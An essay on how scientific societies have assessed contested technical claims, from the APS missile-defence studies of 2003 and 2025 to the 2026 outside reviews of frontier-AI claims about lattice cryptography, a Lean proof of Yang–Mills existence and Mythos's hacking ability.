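The society reviewed missile defence again in 2003 and 2025. The 2003 study examined how to hit missiles in the boost phase, and the 2025 report covered the broader question of whether the United States could stop an attack by North Korea. Both dealt mainly with interceptor rockets, which the 1987 study had left out. Neither panel used classified information, so the society did not have to let the Pentagon review its text in return for access.

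### The 2003 study

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and by 2003 the Bush administration had a $600 million boost-phase programme, according to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003). The society convened a panel because the public had little quantitative information about whether such a defence was feasible, as Barton, Falcone and colleagues explain in *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (2004). The report's twelve authors included four academics, two people from the Sandia and Los Alamos weapons laboratories, and specialists in radar, rockets and guidance. The MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation helped pay for the study, as they had for the one in the 1980s, and a committee of six again reviewed the text in place of the journal's referees.

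This time the society told the panel in advance to take "no position with regard to the wisdom of deployment", according to Physics Today's *Boost Intercept Study Completed* (2003), and the panel made no recommendations.

The panel worked entirely from open literature and its own calculations. Because there were things it could not know, it mostly made assumptions that favoured the defence. The panel's members wrote in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, published in Physics Today, that they had limited the attacker to the missile technology of the early 1960s, while the defender could use anything that might be ready to deploy in ten years. If a defence fails even under those assumptions, secret data about real equipment are unlikely to change the result.

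### Three or four minutes

The central argument is about how much time an interceptor has to reach its target. A typical liquid-fuelled intercontinental missile burns for about four minutes and a solid-fuelled one for about three. The defender needs 45 to 65 seconds to detect the launch and work out the missile's direction well enough to fire. That leaves the interceptor less than 170 seconds to reach a liquid-fuelled missile and less than 120 to reach a solid-fuelled one. It often has less, because a missile may be going fast enough to reach the United States up to 40 seconds before its fuel would normally run out.

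The interceptor typically has to travel at least 500 km in that time. Suppose it accelerates steadily for 50 seconds to a speed of 5 km per second. Ignoring gravity and air, the distance it covers in T seconds is:

distance = 5 km/s × (T − 25 s)

A 5 km/s interceptor can travel 725 km in 170 seconds and 475 km in 120 seconds. If it has to arrive 40 seconds earlier, those distances fall to 525 km and 275 km. It is therefore marginal against liquid-fuelled missiles and too slow against solid-fuelled ones, even if the defender fires as soon as possible.

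Barton and colleagues calculated that interceptors would have to reach 6.5 km/s, almost the speed of an intercontinental missile, to protect all 50 states from North Korea's liquid-fuelled missiles. Against solid-fuelled missiles, they would have to reach about 10 km/s in a quarter of the time a missile takes to reach its own top speed. Nobody had built such a rocket. Most interceptions would also happen over China, and the Chinese might mistake a salvo of large rockets flying towards them for an attack.

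Missiles launched from Iran would be harder to intercept because Iran is bigger. Interceptors based in the Persian Gulf and flying at 10 km/s would give commanders about 15 seconds to decide whether to fire at a liquid-fuelled missile. The panel thought it impractical to defend the whole United States against solid-fuelled missiles.

Interceptors in orbit avoid the problem of geography but, like the laser satellites planned in the 1980s, most would be out of range when an attack came. The panel estimated that at least 1,600 would be needed to stop a single solid-fuelled missile, and about 700 to stop a liquid-fuelled one. The larger fleet would weigh at least 2,000 tonnes, and launching it would require five to ten times the country's annual launch capacity.

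The panel also assessed the Airborne Laser. Its estimated range of 600 km against liquid-fuelled missiles was enough to defend against launches from North Korea, but not from Iran unless the aircraft could fly over the Caspian Sea or Turkmenistan. Its estimated range of 300 km against solid-fuelled missiles was too short for either country.

Hitting the booster stops the missile from accelerating, but the warhead may survive and fall short of its target, perhaps on Canada or another friendly country. To avoid this, the defender would sometimes have to hit the missile within a window of five to ten seconds.

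Some of the panel's findings were favourable. It found no fundamental obstacle to steering an interceptor into an accelerating missile, and it thought a defence against slow-burning liquid-fuelled missiles from a small country might be feasible. The public heard a harsher version, with Physics Today quoting the authors as concluding that "none of the boost-phase defense concepts studied would be viable" for the foreseeable future.

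### Objections to the 2003 study

The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, a successor to SDIO, responded with a three-sentence statement, according to press reports collected in the American Physical Society's *Missile Defense*. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, called the study "the first honest-to-God assessment of what's scientifically possible". He joined the society's next panel.

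The best technical objection came from Michael Levi (2004), in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense Debate Continues*. He called the study the most thorough public examination of the subject, but thought it was wrong to assume that the defender must wait for a fairly precise track of the missile before firing. If he was right, the panel had been less generous to the defence than it believed. Firing ten seconds earlier adds about 50 km to the reach of a 5 km/s interceptor. But an interceptor that leaves early in roughly the right direction has to carry more fuel to correct its course, which makes it heavier and slower.

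Richard Garwin, the IBM physicist and critic of SDI, had a different complaint. In 1999 he had proposed putting 18-tonne interceptors with a speed of about 8 km/s on cargo ships near North Korea. The panel wrote that interceptors would have to be faster and larger than those usually proposed. Garwin's proposal was for that kind of rocket, and in *Boost-Phase Intercept of North Korean Hwasong-15 Launched Against the United States* (Garwin, 2022), he asked whether the panel's members had even read it. He also thought they had dismissed the idea too readily by assuming that North Korea could soon have solid-fuelled missiles.

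The panel had written that such missiles might appear within 10 to 15 years. North Korea first tested one in April 2023, almost 20 years later, so Garwin's system might have been useful for some years if the Pentagon had built it quickly. But he was also assuming that North Korea would not speed up its work in response.

### A second opinion with secret data

Congress ordered an independent review of the whole missile-defence programme, and the National Academies published it in 2012. The Academies' committee did have access to classified information, so its report is a useful check on the society's.

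The two agree on boost-phase defence. The committee found that it was "not practical or cost effective under real-world conditions", apart from one or two minor exceptions, and advised the Pentagon to stop funding it. Interceptors in orbit would cost at least ten times as much as any alternative. The committee also in effect considered Levi's point, and found that firing earlier than the 2003 panel had assumed would be counterproductive. These findings appear in the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025).

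The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because David Barton, a radar specialist, served on both panels. The committee was also criticised, even though it had access to secret data. George Lewis and Theodore Postol, two scientists who had long studied missile defence, called its report "astonishing" and full of flawed assumptions, SpaceNews reported. They objected to how the committee had modelled the interceptors and their targets, which outsiders could examine without a clearance.

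The committee also assessed the defence the United States had already built, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which has interceptors in Alaska and California. Each interceptor carries a kill vehicle, a small craft that steers itself into a warhead in space. According to Physics Today's *Experts say improvements are needed in US missile defense system* (2012), the committee thought the system gave "early, but fragile" protection against North Korea. It also proposed a redesign with new interceptors and with radars better able to tell warheads from decoys. The 2003 panel had not tried anything like this, and would have had difficulty without inside knowledge.

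### The report the society withdrew

In February 2022 the society released a 54-page report by a group of 13, led by Frederick Lamb of the University of Illinois, who had co-chaired the 2003 study. *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable* (Thomas, 2022) reports that the group did much less analysis of its own than the earlier panels and relied mainly on published documents. The main exception was the section on boost-phase defence, which contained the report's errors.

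The report rejected Airborne Patrol, a scheme Garwin and Postol had been promoting in which drones carrying fast interceptors would circle off the North Korean coast. Garwin found that results labelled as those of a 5 km/s interceptor came from one that could not reach 4 km/s. In about 195 seconds of flight, a rocket that is 1 km/s slower travels roughly 170 km less. The drones would have to stay 100 to 200 km offshore to be safe, so an error of that size could determine whether the scheme worked.

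On 27 May 2022 he and Postol took the complaint to congressional staff and at least one member of Congress. The society admitted the mistakes on 19 September. The New York Times' *Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense* (2022) said the mistakes had "downplayed the effectiveness of a novel plan for shooting down missiles".

The society's statement appears in a post on an anonymous blog about the Livermore laboratory, *American Physical Society's response* (2023). In it, the society reported two errors, both in the boost-phase section. Garwin's was very probably one of them. Nine independent experts had reviewed the report and the Council had approved it. After confirming the errors, the society took the whole report off its website, told Congress and the administration, and recruited another reviewer. The corrected version is dated February 2025, three years after the original.

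Garwin had a stake in the outcome, as Gregory Canavan had in 1987, and he knew the subject better than most referees would. Both times, the society heard from its most motivated critic only after publication.

### What changed in the revision

Four of the authors first published the new boost-phase calculations separately, in the journal Space and Defense in 2024. The American Physical Society's note *Technical information regarding the ICBM intercept calculations* (2025) lists the mass, fuel and burn time of every rocket in the model. It defines an interceptor's speed as the speed it actually reaches when fired straight up from a drone at 15 km, after losses to gravity and air resistance. Readers can now check this speed, which was wrong in 2022.

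If anything, the new model's assumptions favour Garwin. To reach 5 km/s, its interceptor carries a kill vehicle of only 35 kg, and the analysis did not cover whether one that light could work. The 2003 panel had put the minimum at about 90 kg.

With the right speed, the drones do have some use. The case considered was a Hwasong-15, a North Korean liquid-fuelled missile that burns for 289 seconds, launched towards Boston from near the Chinese border. If North Korean air defences reach 100 km out to sea, drones could stop the missile from a strip of the Sea of Japan. They would have to fire as soon as they could, with no time for a decision. A 30-second pause to make one would reduce the interceptor's reach by about 120 km. If the air defences reach 200 km, the strip almost disappears.

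By the time the correction appeared, however, North Korea had a different missile, the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which it tested three times in 2023. It burns for only about 170 seconds, and the interceptor must hit it within 145 seconds to protect Boston. Detection takes 45 of those seconds, which leaves the interceptor 100 seconds to fly. If the missile is launched from the same site, there is no safe position for the drones.

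Part of the remaining disagreement is about what a defence must achieve, which is not a technical question. The authors required an interception of the Hwasong-15 within 260 seconds of launch, so that the warhead could not land anywhere in Alaska. Garwin pointed out that 285 seconds would be enough to keep a missile aimed at Boston from hitting the United States. He wrote that physics can determine where the warhead would fall, but not whether the Alaska condition is necessary. The authors replied that the extra time would help little, because by then the interceptor is chasing a missile that is accelerating away from it.

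The revision kept the broad conclusions. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) quotes the original as saying that many of the hard problems would probably remain unsolved for 15 years or longer, and the new text has nearly the same sentence. The verdict on the midcourse system is also almost the same as the one Responsible Statecraft (2022) quoted.

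### The verdict on the existing defence

The 2025 report has ten authors. Five work at universities and two at the weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore. Its co-chair Laura Grego is at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had campaigned against SDI, and Coyle was at another organisation that favours arms control. These affiliations made the panel easier to attack as partisan than the one in 2003, although Coyle had also run the Pentagon's office for weapons testing.

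The authors looked 15 years ahead and asked whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile, or ten fired in quick succession. They left out Russian and Chinese missiles and any missile with several warheads, all of which would be harder to stop.

The midcourse system had 44 interceptors and had hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. Only two had used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile. When a test included decoys, they were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to look for the difference. The Missile Defense Agency told Breaking Defense in 2022 that recent tests had succeeded in "operationally realistic scenarios".

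If each interceptor has a 55% chance of hitting, roughly in line with the test record, and the defender fires four at each of ten warheads, using 40 of the 44 interceptors, the chance that all four miss a given warhead is 0.45⁴, or about 4%. The chance that at least one of the ten warheads gets through is then about 34%. This assumes that there are no decoys and that failures are independent. If the interceptors share a design flaw, or all home in on the same balloon decoy, firing more of them does not help. With convincing decoys, 11 objects would use up the entire stock at four interceptors each.

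The American Physical Society panel concluded that within 15 years the system could not provide "a robust or reliable capability against more than the simplest attacks". It also quoted the Pentagon's testing office, which said in 2024 that the system had shown it could defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the panel expected North Korea to have better decoys than that, and the testing office had not said how the system would perform against them.

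In one place the panel went further than its evidence, a mistake the society had avoided in 2003. The panel had excluded the strategic value of a limited defence from its study, and its leaders said they were making no policy recommendations. Yet it concluded the midcourse chapter by saying that the programme's drawbacks outweigh its potential benefits. The technical findings alone can't support that judgement, since a defence that sometimes works may still deter an attack or save a city.

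### Golden Dome

Shortly before the revised report came out, President Trump issued an order for Golden Dome that requires defences against Russia and China as well as smaller powers. Grego used the panel's midcourse finding to argue against the plan in *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), a talk at a society meeting. She said that redirecting midcourse systems against Russian and Chinese missiles would be costly and ineffective, and would encourage an arms race.

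The step from North Korea to Russia is sound for the existing interceptors, which can hardly do better against more missiles and better decoys. It is less sound for Golden Dome as a whole, because the plan includes weapons that nobody has built yet. For interceptors in orbit, the report's more useful contribution is a method for estimating how many are necessary:

| Attack | Firing at once | With 30 seconds to decide |
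|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid) | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The fourfold difference between the two missiles comes from timing. The interceptors in this calculation take about 40 seconds to reach 4 km/s. They have 220 seconds to reach the liquid-fuelled missile, enough to travel about 800 km, but only 120 seconds to reach the solid-fuelled one, enough for about 400 km. Halving the range quarters the area that each interceptor can protect, so the defender needs four times as many. The number of interceptors needed also rises in proportion to the number of missiles fired together. By this rule, 100 solid-fuelled missiles launched at once from one area would require 160,000 interceptors.

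Supporters' strongest reply is that launches have become cheap. Using the National Academies' 2012 prices, the panel estimated that 5,500 interceptors, weighing about 3,300 tonnes, would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. But it also reported that SpaceX planned to build and launch its Starlink satellites for about $3 million a tonne. At that price the same fleet would cost about $10 billion. The panel doubted, for reasons of procurement rather than physics, that the Pentagon could buy so cheaply, and no military programme had done so.

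Even at Starlink's price, the attacker keeps the advantage. For each liquid-fuelled missile added to the salvo, the defender would need about 550 more interceptors, costing around $1 billion. The panel put the price of one more missile at about $20 million. The defender would therefore spend 50 times as much as the attacker, rather than the panel's figure of 1,000 times.

Supporters can also hope that better sensors will shorten the delay. In *Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Williams and Dahlgren (2022) mapped what a 4 km/s interceptor could protect after delays of 75 and 50 seconds. The 25 seconds saved would add about 100 km to its reach. The society's panel accepted that machine learning and improved sensors might shorten the delay, but said that nobody had yet quantified the gain. The case for better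 sensors is a newer form of Levi's 2004 objection, and the delay is probably the assumption most worth rechecking as the technology improves. A shorter delay would help less against a missile with an even shorter burn, and the 2003 panel thought that burns of 130 seconds were certainly possible.

### Does a society need secret data?

| Study | Information | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1987, beam weapons | Classified briefings; Pentagon review of the text | Size of the gaps; one figure wrong by a factor of five |
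| 2003, boost phase | Open sources only | Whether the defender must wait so long to fire |
| 2012, National Academies | Classified access | Assumptions about interceptors and targets |
| 2025, North Korean missiles | Open sources only | Interceptor speed, wrong in the 2022 version |

Open sources were enough to assess boost-phase defence, because the answer depends on how long missiles burn, how fast rockets accelerate and where the coastlines are. Anyone can look up the geography, and outside analysts can estimate burn times from flight tests. The committee with clearances reached the same conclusion as the panel without them. The one serious error in the open studies was a modelling mistake that secret documents would not have prevented, and Garwin could find it because the results were public.

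Working without classified data also makes a study easier to dismiss, and the Missile Defense Agency had played down earlier outside studies for that reason. According to Thomas, when someone raised this in 2022, Lamb answered that his group had drawn on the National Academies' report, which was written with access to classified data, and on audits by the GAO and the Pentagon's testing office. That was a fair answer, but it means the group relied on others for its inside knowledge. Without those auditors, who can see the secret records and must report publicly, it could have said little about how well the midcourse system performs. Such material can also arrive late. The agency took seven years to release an unclassified summary of a study of decoys by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government.

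The 1987 study needed both published physics and help from inside the programme. The physics was enough to calculate how powerful a chemical laser had to be. But no public auditor was reporting how much power the best laser had produced, so the study group needed insiders to provide that figure, and the security review distorted it.

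## Who checks claims about frontier AI today, and what have computing societies done?

The physicists left battle-management software out of their 1987 study. It was a subject for computer scientists, and one of them had already started a public argument about it. In 1985 SDIO set up a panel on computing for battle management and recruited David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada and a longtime adviser to the US Navy, at $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985 and explained in eight short essays why he thought nobody could make the software trustworthy. American Scientist printed the essays that autumn, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of computer scientists, reprinted them in its magazine in December.

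Parnas began with the way programs fail. An engineer can test a bridge at a few loads and assume it behaves similarly at the loads in between, but a program has a vast number of separate states, and a tiny change in its input can send it down a path nobody has tried. Programmers normally cope by fixing faults as users run into them. SDI's software would have to work in its first real battle, against weapons and tactics its programmers could only guess at, and the battle would be over before anyone could fix anything. Parnas didn't think mathematical proof would help either, because it requires an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody could write one for SDI.

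The rest of the panel disagreed, reporting in December 1985 that the software was feasible if designers gave up tight central control. The Office of Technology Assessment came closer to Parnas's view in 1988, when it judged that the system had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a war.

ACM as a body did much less. In October 1984 its Council passed a resolution on computer systems and risk, which named military systems among those that lives depended on. The resolution gave the public questions to ask about any such system: what happens if it fails, how reliable it needs to be, how its reliability was estimated, and whether the people who made the estimate were independent of those with a stake in the system. ACM also started an online forum on computer risks in 1985. But the resolution did not mention SDI, and ACM apparently never commissioned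 a study that put those questions to SDIO.

### Surveys, statements and briefings

The other large computing societies are the IEEE, an engineering body with a big computing branch, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Most of what the three societies have published on frontier AI in 2025 and 2026 is opinion or advice.

| Type | Example | What it is based on |
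|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | IEEE's yearly poll of technology executives | What respondents expect |
| Policy statement | Advice from ACM's US policy committee and IEEE-USA on the White House's AI Action Plan, 2025 | Members' judgement |
| Short briefing | ACM's TechBriefs, a few pages each; its European committee's 2025 brief on the risks of AI agents | Published research |
| Technical assessment | AAAI's 2025 presidential panel report, in part | Published research and a survey |

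The AAAI report is the closest thing to the physicists' study. Francesca Rossi of IBM, then the association's president, led a panel of about two dozen researchers that began work in mid-2024 and published the report in March 2025. The report describes the state of research and the open problems in 17 topics, such as reasoning, factual accuracy, AI agents and safety. The panel also surveyed the research community and got 475 replies, about two-thirds of them from academics.

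In the best-known result, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area. The survey also found that 79% thought public perceptions of AI's abilities did not match reality. The respondents were self-selected, so the survey has no meaningful margin of error, unlike the Hart survey of physicists.

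Parts of the report quickly became outdated. To show that language models were unreliable, the panel cited SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on which the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic had got fewer than half right as of December 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored over 62% in February 2025, before the report was published. The panel also wanted more research into guaranteeing that models reason correctly. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. Computers now check each step of many AI proofs, which provides the kind of guarantee the panel wanted, at least in mathematics.

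The 76% figure is harder to judge. There is no agreed definition of general intelligence, and developers have changed their methods as well as their scale, so a respondent who was pessimistic in 2025 could still claim to be right. Nor can anyone recalculate a poll result the way Canavan recalculated the physicists' figures for laser power.

There is no public sign that ACM, AAAI or the IEEE has examined a developer's unpublished evidence about a frontier model. Computing societies have mostly covered this year's disputed claims as news. For instance, when rumours spread that AI had broken encryption, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, published *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026), in which experts weighed the claims. Such coverage is useful to members, but it is journalism. The societies' members know how to check such claims, and this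 autumn they have been doing so in small groups outside the societies.

### The regular assessors

Several kinds of organisation now examine frontier models routinely. They differ in what they can see, who pays them and what they can publish.

| Assessor | Access | Money | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Some models before release, by voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | Limited by security and by agreements with developers |
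| International AI Safety Report | Mainly published evidence | Governments, chiefly the UK | Writers control the content |
| METR, a non-profit evaluator | Varies; sometimes unreleased models and internal information | Donations; free use of models, but no fees from developers for evaluations | Usually free, with at least one exception |
| Auditors under the Illinois law | Annual audits of large developers from 2028 | Presumably the developers | Untested |
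| Auditors under the White House accord | Not yet settled | The companies hire them | Untested |

The government institutes come closest to the position of the 1987 study group, because developers give them access to models before the public gets it. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly published test results for a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1, naming both models. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 instead pooled results from more than 30 models, which is useful for following the field but not much help in checking one company's claim. A government institute also answers to ministers, who may want to attract AI companies or to regulate them.

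The International AI Safety Report has the opposite strengths. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and about 30 countries nominated advisers. The writers have full discretion over the text, but they summarise evidence that is mostly public, so they can do little to check a claim when a company hasn't released the evidence for it.

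METR has had more access to inside information. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how the model was trained. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's text. METR disclosed this at the top of its report and said that it was not true of the other reports on its website. The physicists of 1987 accepted a similar bargain, but the Pentagon could remove only secrets. A company's communications department has broader interests than protecting secrets, and readers can't tell what, if anything, OpenAI changed.

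Evaluators have tried to set rules for themselves through their association, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose AEF-1 standard lists minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman illustrates the loopholes with an invented family of rag dolls, one of whom evaluates his sister's company while she offers him a job. The example shows what the rules allow, but it is not evidence that any real evaluator has bent a result.

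The most difficult objection on the list concerns future access. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may not be invited back, and no disclosure form can fix that as long as the company chooses its evaluators. The APS was less exposed to this pressure because it wanted to produce one report and had no plans to return to SDIO every few months for another review.

Public bodies also have financial conflicts of interest. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed reported that a United Nations panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026), he reported that the UN had then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties, like the 1987 study group's links to SDI, do not determine whether a judgement is sound, but they make it more important that outsiders can check how it was reached.

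Auditors are the newest addition. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may at first have no standard to audit against. No auditor has reported under either scheme, and the audits would mainly test whether a company follows its safety procedures, rather than whether its models can do what it says they can.

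### Twenty-one cryptographers and a lattice

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) took two weeks to assess a specific claim by a frontier developer in November 2026. It is unclear who convened the group, which lists its 21 members alphabetically and names no chair or founder. Most are academics at universities such as MIT, Stanford and the National University of Singapore, and a few have industry posts. All serve in a personal capacity.

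Steve Weis, who announced the group, works at Anthropic, the company whose results it was about to judge. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported on 29 November that Weis said CIRG was independent and "not an Anthropic group". By then the group had not said how it chose what to review, how it would publish or whether it had any formal authority.

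CIRG published its first assessment the next day, 30 November, the same day Anthropic released the papers it assessed. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic had shared a collection of mathematical results with "several of us" two weeks earlier, on 16 November. By comparison, the Pentagon took 197 days just to clear the physicists' text.

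A lattice is a regular grid of points. Finding the grid point nearest to some other point is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions, and cryptographers use that difficulty to protect data. They expect the problem to stay hard even for quantum computers, which could break much of the cryptography now in use. To keep keys short, the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose blocks repeat an algebraic pattern. Cryptographers have always worried that the pattern might also help an attacker.

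Anthropic's main result is a quantum attack that uses it. Call the size of each block n and the number of blocks k. If k stays fixed, the number of steps grows roughly as

n^(C × log n)

where C depends on k. Taking logarithms to base 2, the number of steps is 2 raised to the power C × (log n)². With the best earlier attacks, doubling n roughly doubled the exponent. With this one, going from n = 256 to n = 512 takes (log n)² from 64 to 81, so the exponent grows by only 27%. Larger blocks therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

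However, C is large. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the standards. Ignoring smaller factors, that puts C above 15. The older attacks need less computation, and even they are far beyond practical reach. The standards also keep n fixed at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks, so the formula's slow growth in n doesn't apply to them directly. CIRG still expected somebody to improve the attack soon. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could and make it easy to swap one scheme for another.

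This closely resembles the physicists' method of 1987. CIRG took the claim, worked out what an attacker would need and published how far away that was. Having the mathematics helped a great deal, because a proof means the same thing to every reader, whoever paid for it. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic's proofs also came in a form that a computer can check. The question was narrow, too, whereas the physicists had to assess a whole programme.

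CIRG could not check everything, though. Anthropic said it had found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the repeating pattern. The group called this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. But the strength of that evidence depends on how hard Anthropic searched, and readers have only Anthropic's word for that. CIRG evidently saw the problem, because it urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much work they had put into each.

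The group used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost. It did not name the models or say which of its 21 members had seen the results early. At least one member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design the schemes behind both standards, so he knows them unusually well and has a stake in their survival, much as Avizonis did with the Air Force's lasers.

The drawback of the private fortnight was that rumours spread, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, an older system that protects much of the internet. One cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, posted that he had seen a "very significant" result, but noted that it did not concern RSA. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, treats the episode as a case study and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. The two-week wait was probably justified,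 because without the assessment the public would have heard the phrase "quantum attack on the new standards" with nobody ready to explain the 302 digits.

### The wrong theorem, nearly

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced three results, one each in mathematics, computer science and physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as a kind of raw research data, and said the company had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to understand them. The physics result included a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists. Physicists had used the theory for decades without proving that its equations define anything consistent in four dimensions. Existence is half of a million-dollar prize problem, and the proof did not cover the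 other half, the "mass gap".

OpenAI approached five physicists and mathematicians, who took on the job. David Gross, the chair, shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong force. Arthur Jaffe co-wrote the official description of the prize problem, so he was about as well placed as anyone to judge whether a proof had solved it.

OpenAI's proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The difficulty was that a computer can confirm that a theorem follows, but not that it means what its title says. If someone defines "Yang–Mills theory" too loosely, Lean will correctly verify a statement about something else. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones and hoped to release the proof the following week.

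It took longer. Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that the theorem OpenAI had first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed, so the claim was right but OpenAI's original evidence had not quite established it. Parnas had made the same point in 1985 about missile-defence software, arguing that a proof is worth no more than the statement it proves.

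Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns more generally that readers need to run some tests on AI-written code before they rely on it. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet tested that code systematically.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on. No proof checker would have caught that, and a panel chosen by the company might have been tempted to ignore it.

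The committee's handling of the documents was more controversial. It had held back the proof while checking it, and other researchers objected. In the November statement, the committee defended a short, fixed delay so that a result could come out with an account of what it did and did not establish. But the committee thought the group applying such a policy should not also set it, and wanted physicists to discuss the policy openly, preferably under the auspices of a professional society. Until then it would stop delaying releases, and that day it released all of OpenAI's remaining material, marked as unassessed.

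In 1987 the APS already had rules for releasing its studies, but the Yang–Mills group had to work out its procedure in public, within a month, under criticism from colleagues. CIRG and the Yang–Mills committee also depended on a company choosing to come to them. OpenAI has also set up a standing advisory group on mathematics, which it calls independent. None of these arrangements would help with a claim that a developer didn't want checked.

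### Judging Mythos from outside

Outsiders can sometimes assess a model without the developer's help. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. Sceptics wondered whether the restriction was caution or marketing. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026).

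Epoch split the claim into two skills, finding flaws in software and exploiting them by turning them into working attacks. It found a real jump in exploitation, where Mythos reached a level about seven months earlier than past progress would have led one to expect. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. These separate findings are more useful than a verdict of "overhyped" or "not overhyped", and they give both sides specific points to debate.

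The APS panel of 2003 also worked from open sources, but Epoch's were less independent, since much of the public evidence on a restricted model presumably comes from its developer or from organisations the developer picked. If Anthropic had published only its best results, Epoch would have had trouble noticing. Epoch also admitted in January 2025 that it should have been more open about OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch had built. Readers can still trace the argument in the Mythos review to evidence they can look up.

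### The findings nobody outside can check

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, did not affect the new American standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

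The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Three days before the statement, the National Security Agency had urged a faster move to the new standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record. No independent cryptographer has publicly confirmed it.

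There are decent reasons to believe the companies anyway. Two competitors reported similar findings, and two governments backed them. Both companies had also planned to replace their own cryptography several years from now and are moving that up to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and would be an odd thing to do for publicity. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a commentary written the same day, Zvi (2026) accepts that the discoveries are real but rejects some people's word for them, "cracked".

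But "weakness" is a broad term that includes even the lattice attack, which needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. A reader of the joint statement can't tell whether the new attacks would take a large data centre a year or remain out of reach for decades, since "not an immediate threat" could describe either. CIRG answered this question about the lattice papers because it had access to them.

Secrecy is easier to defend here than it was in 1987, because someone who understood the withheld methods might be able to use them, whereas the study group's calculations were not enough to build a laser. Anthropic has published details when the risk was lower. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, so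 anyone could check the details for mistakes. The December findings matter far more to the public, but people have to trust two companies and two governments that they are correct.

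## Could a computing society produce such a study of frontier AI?

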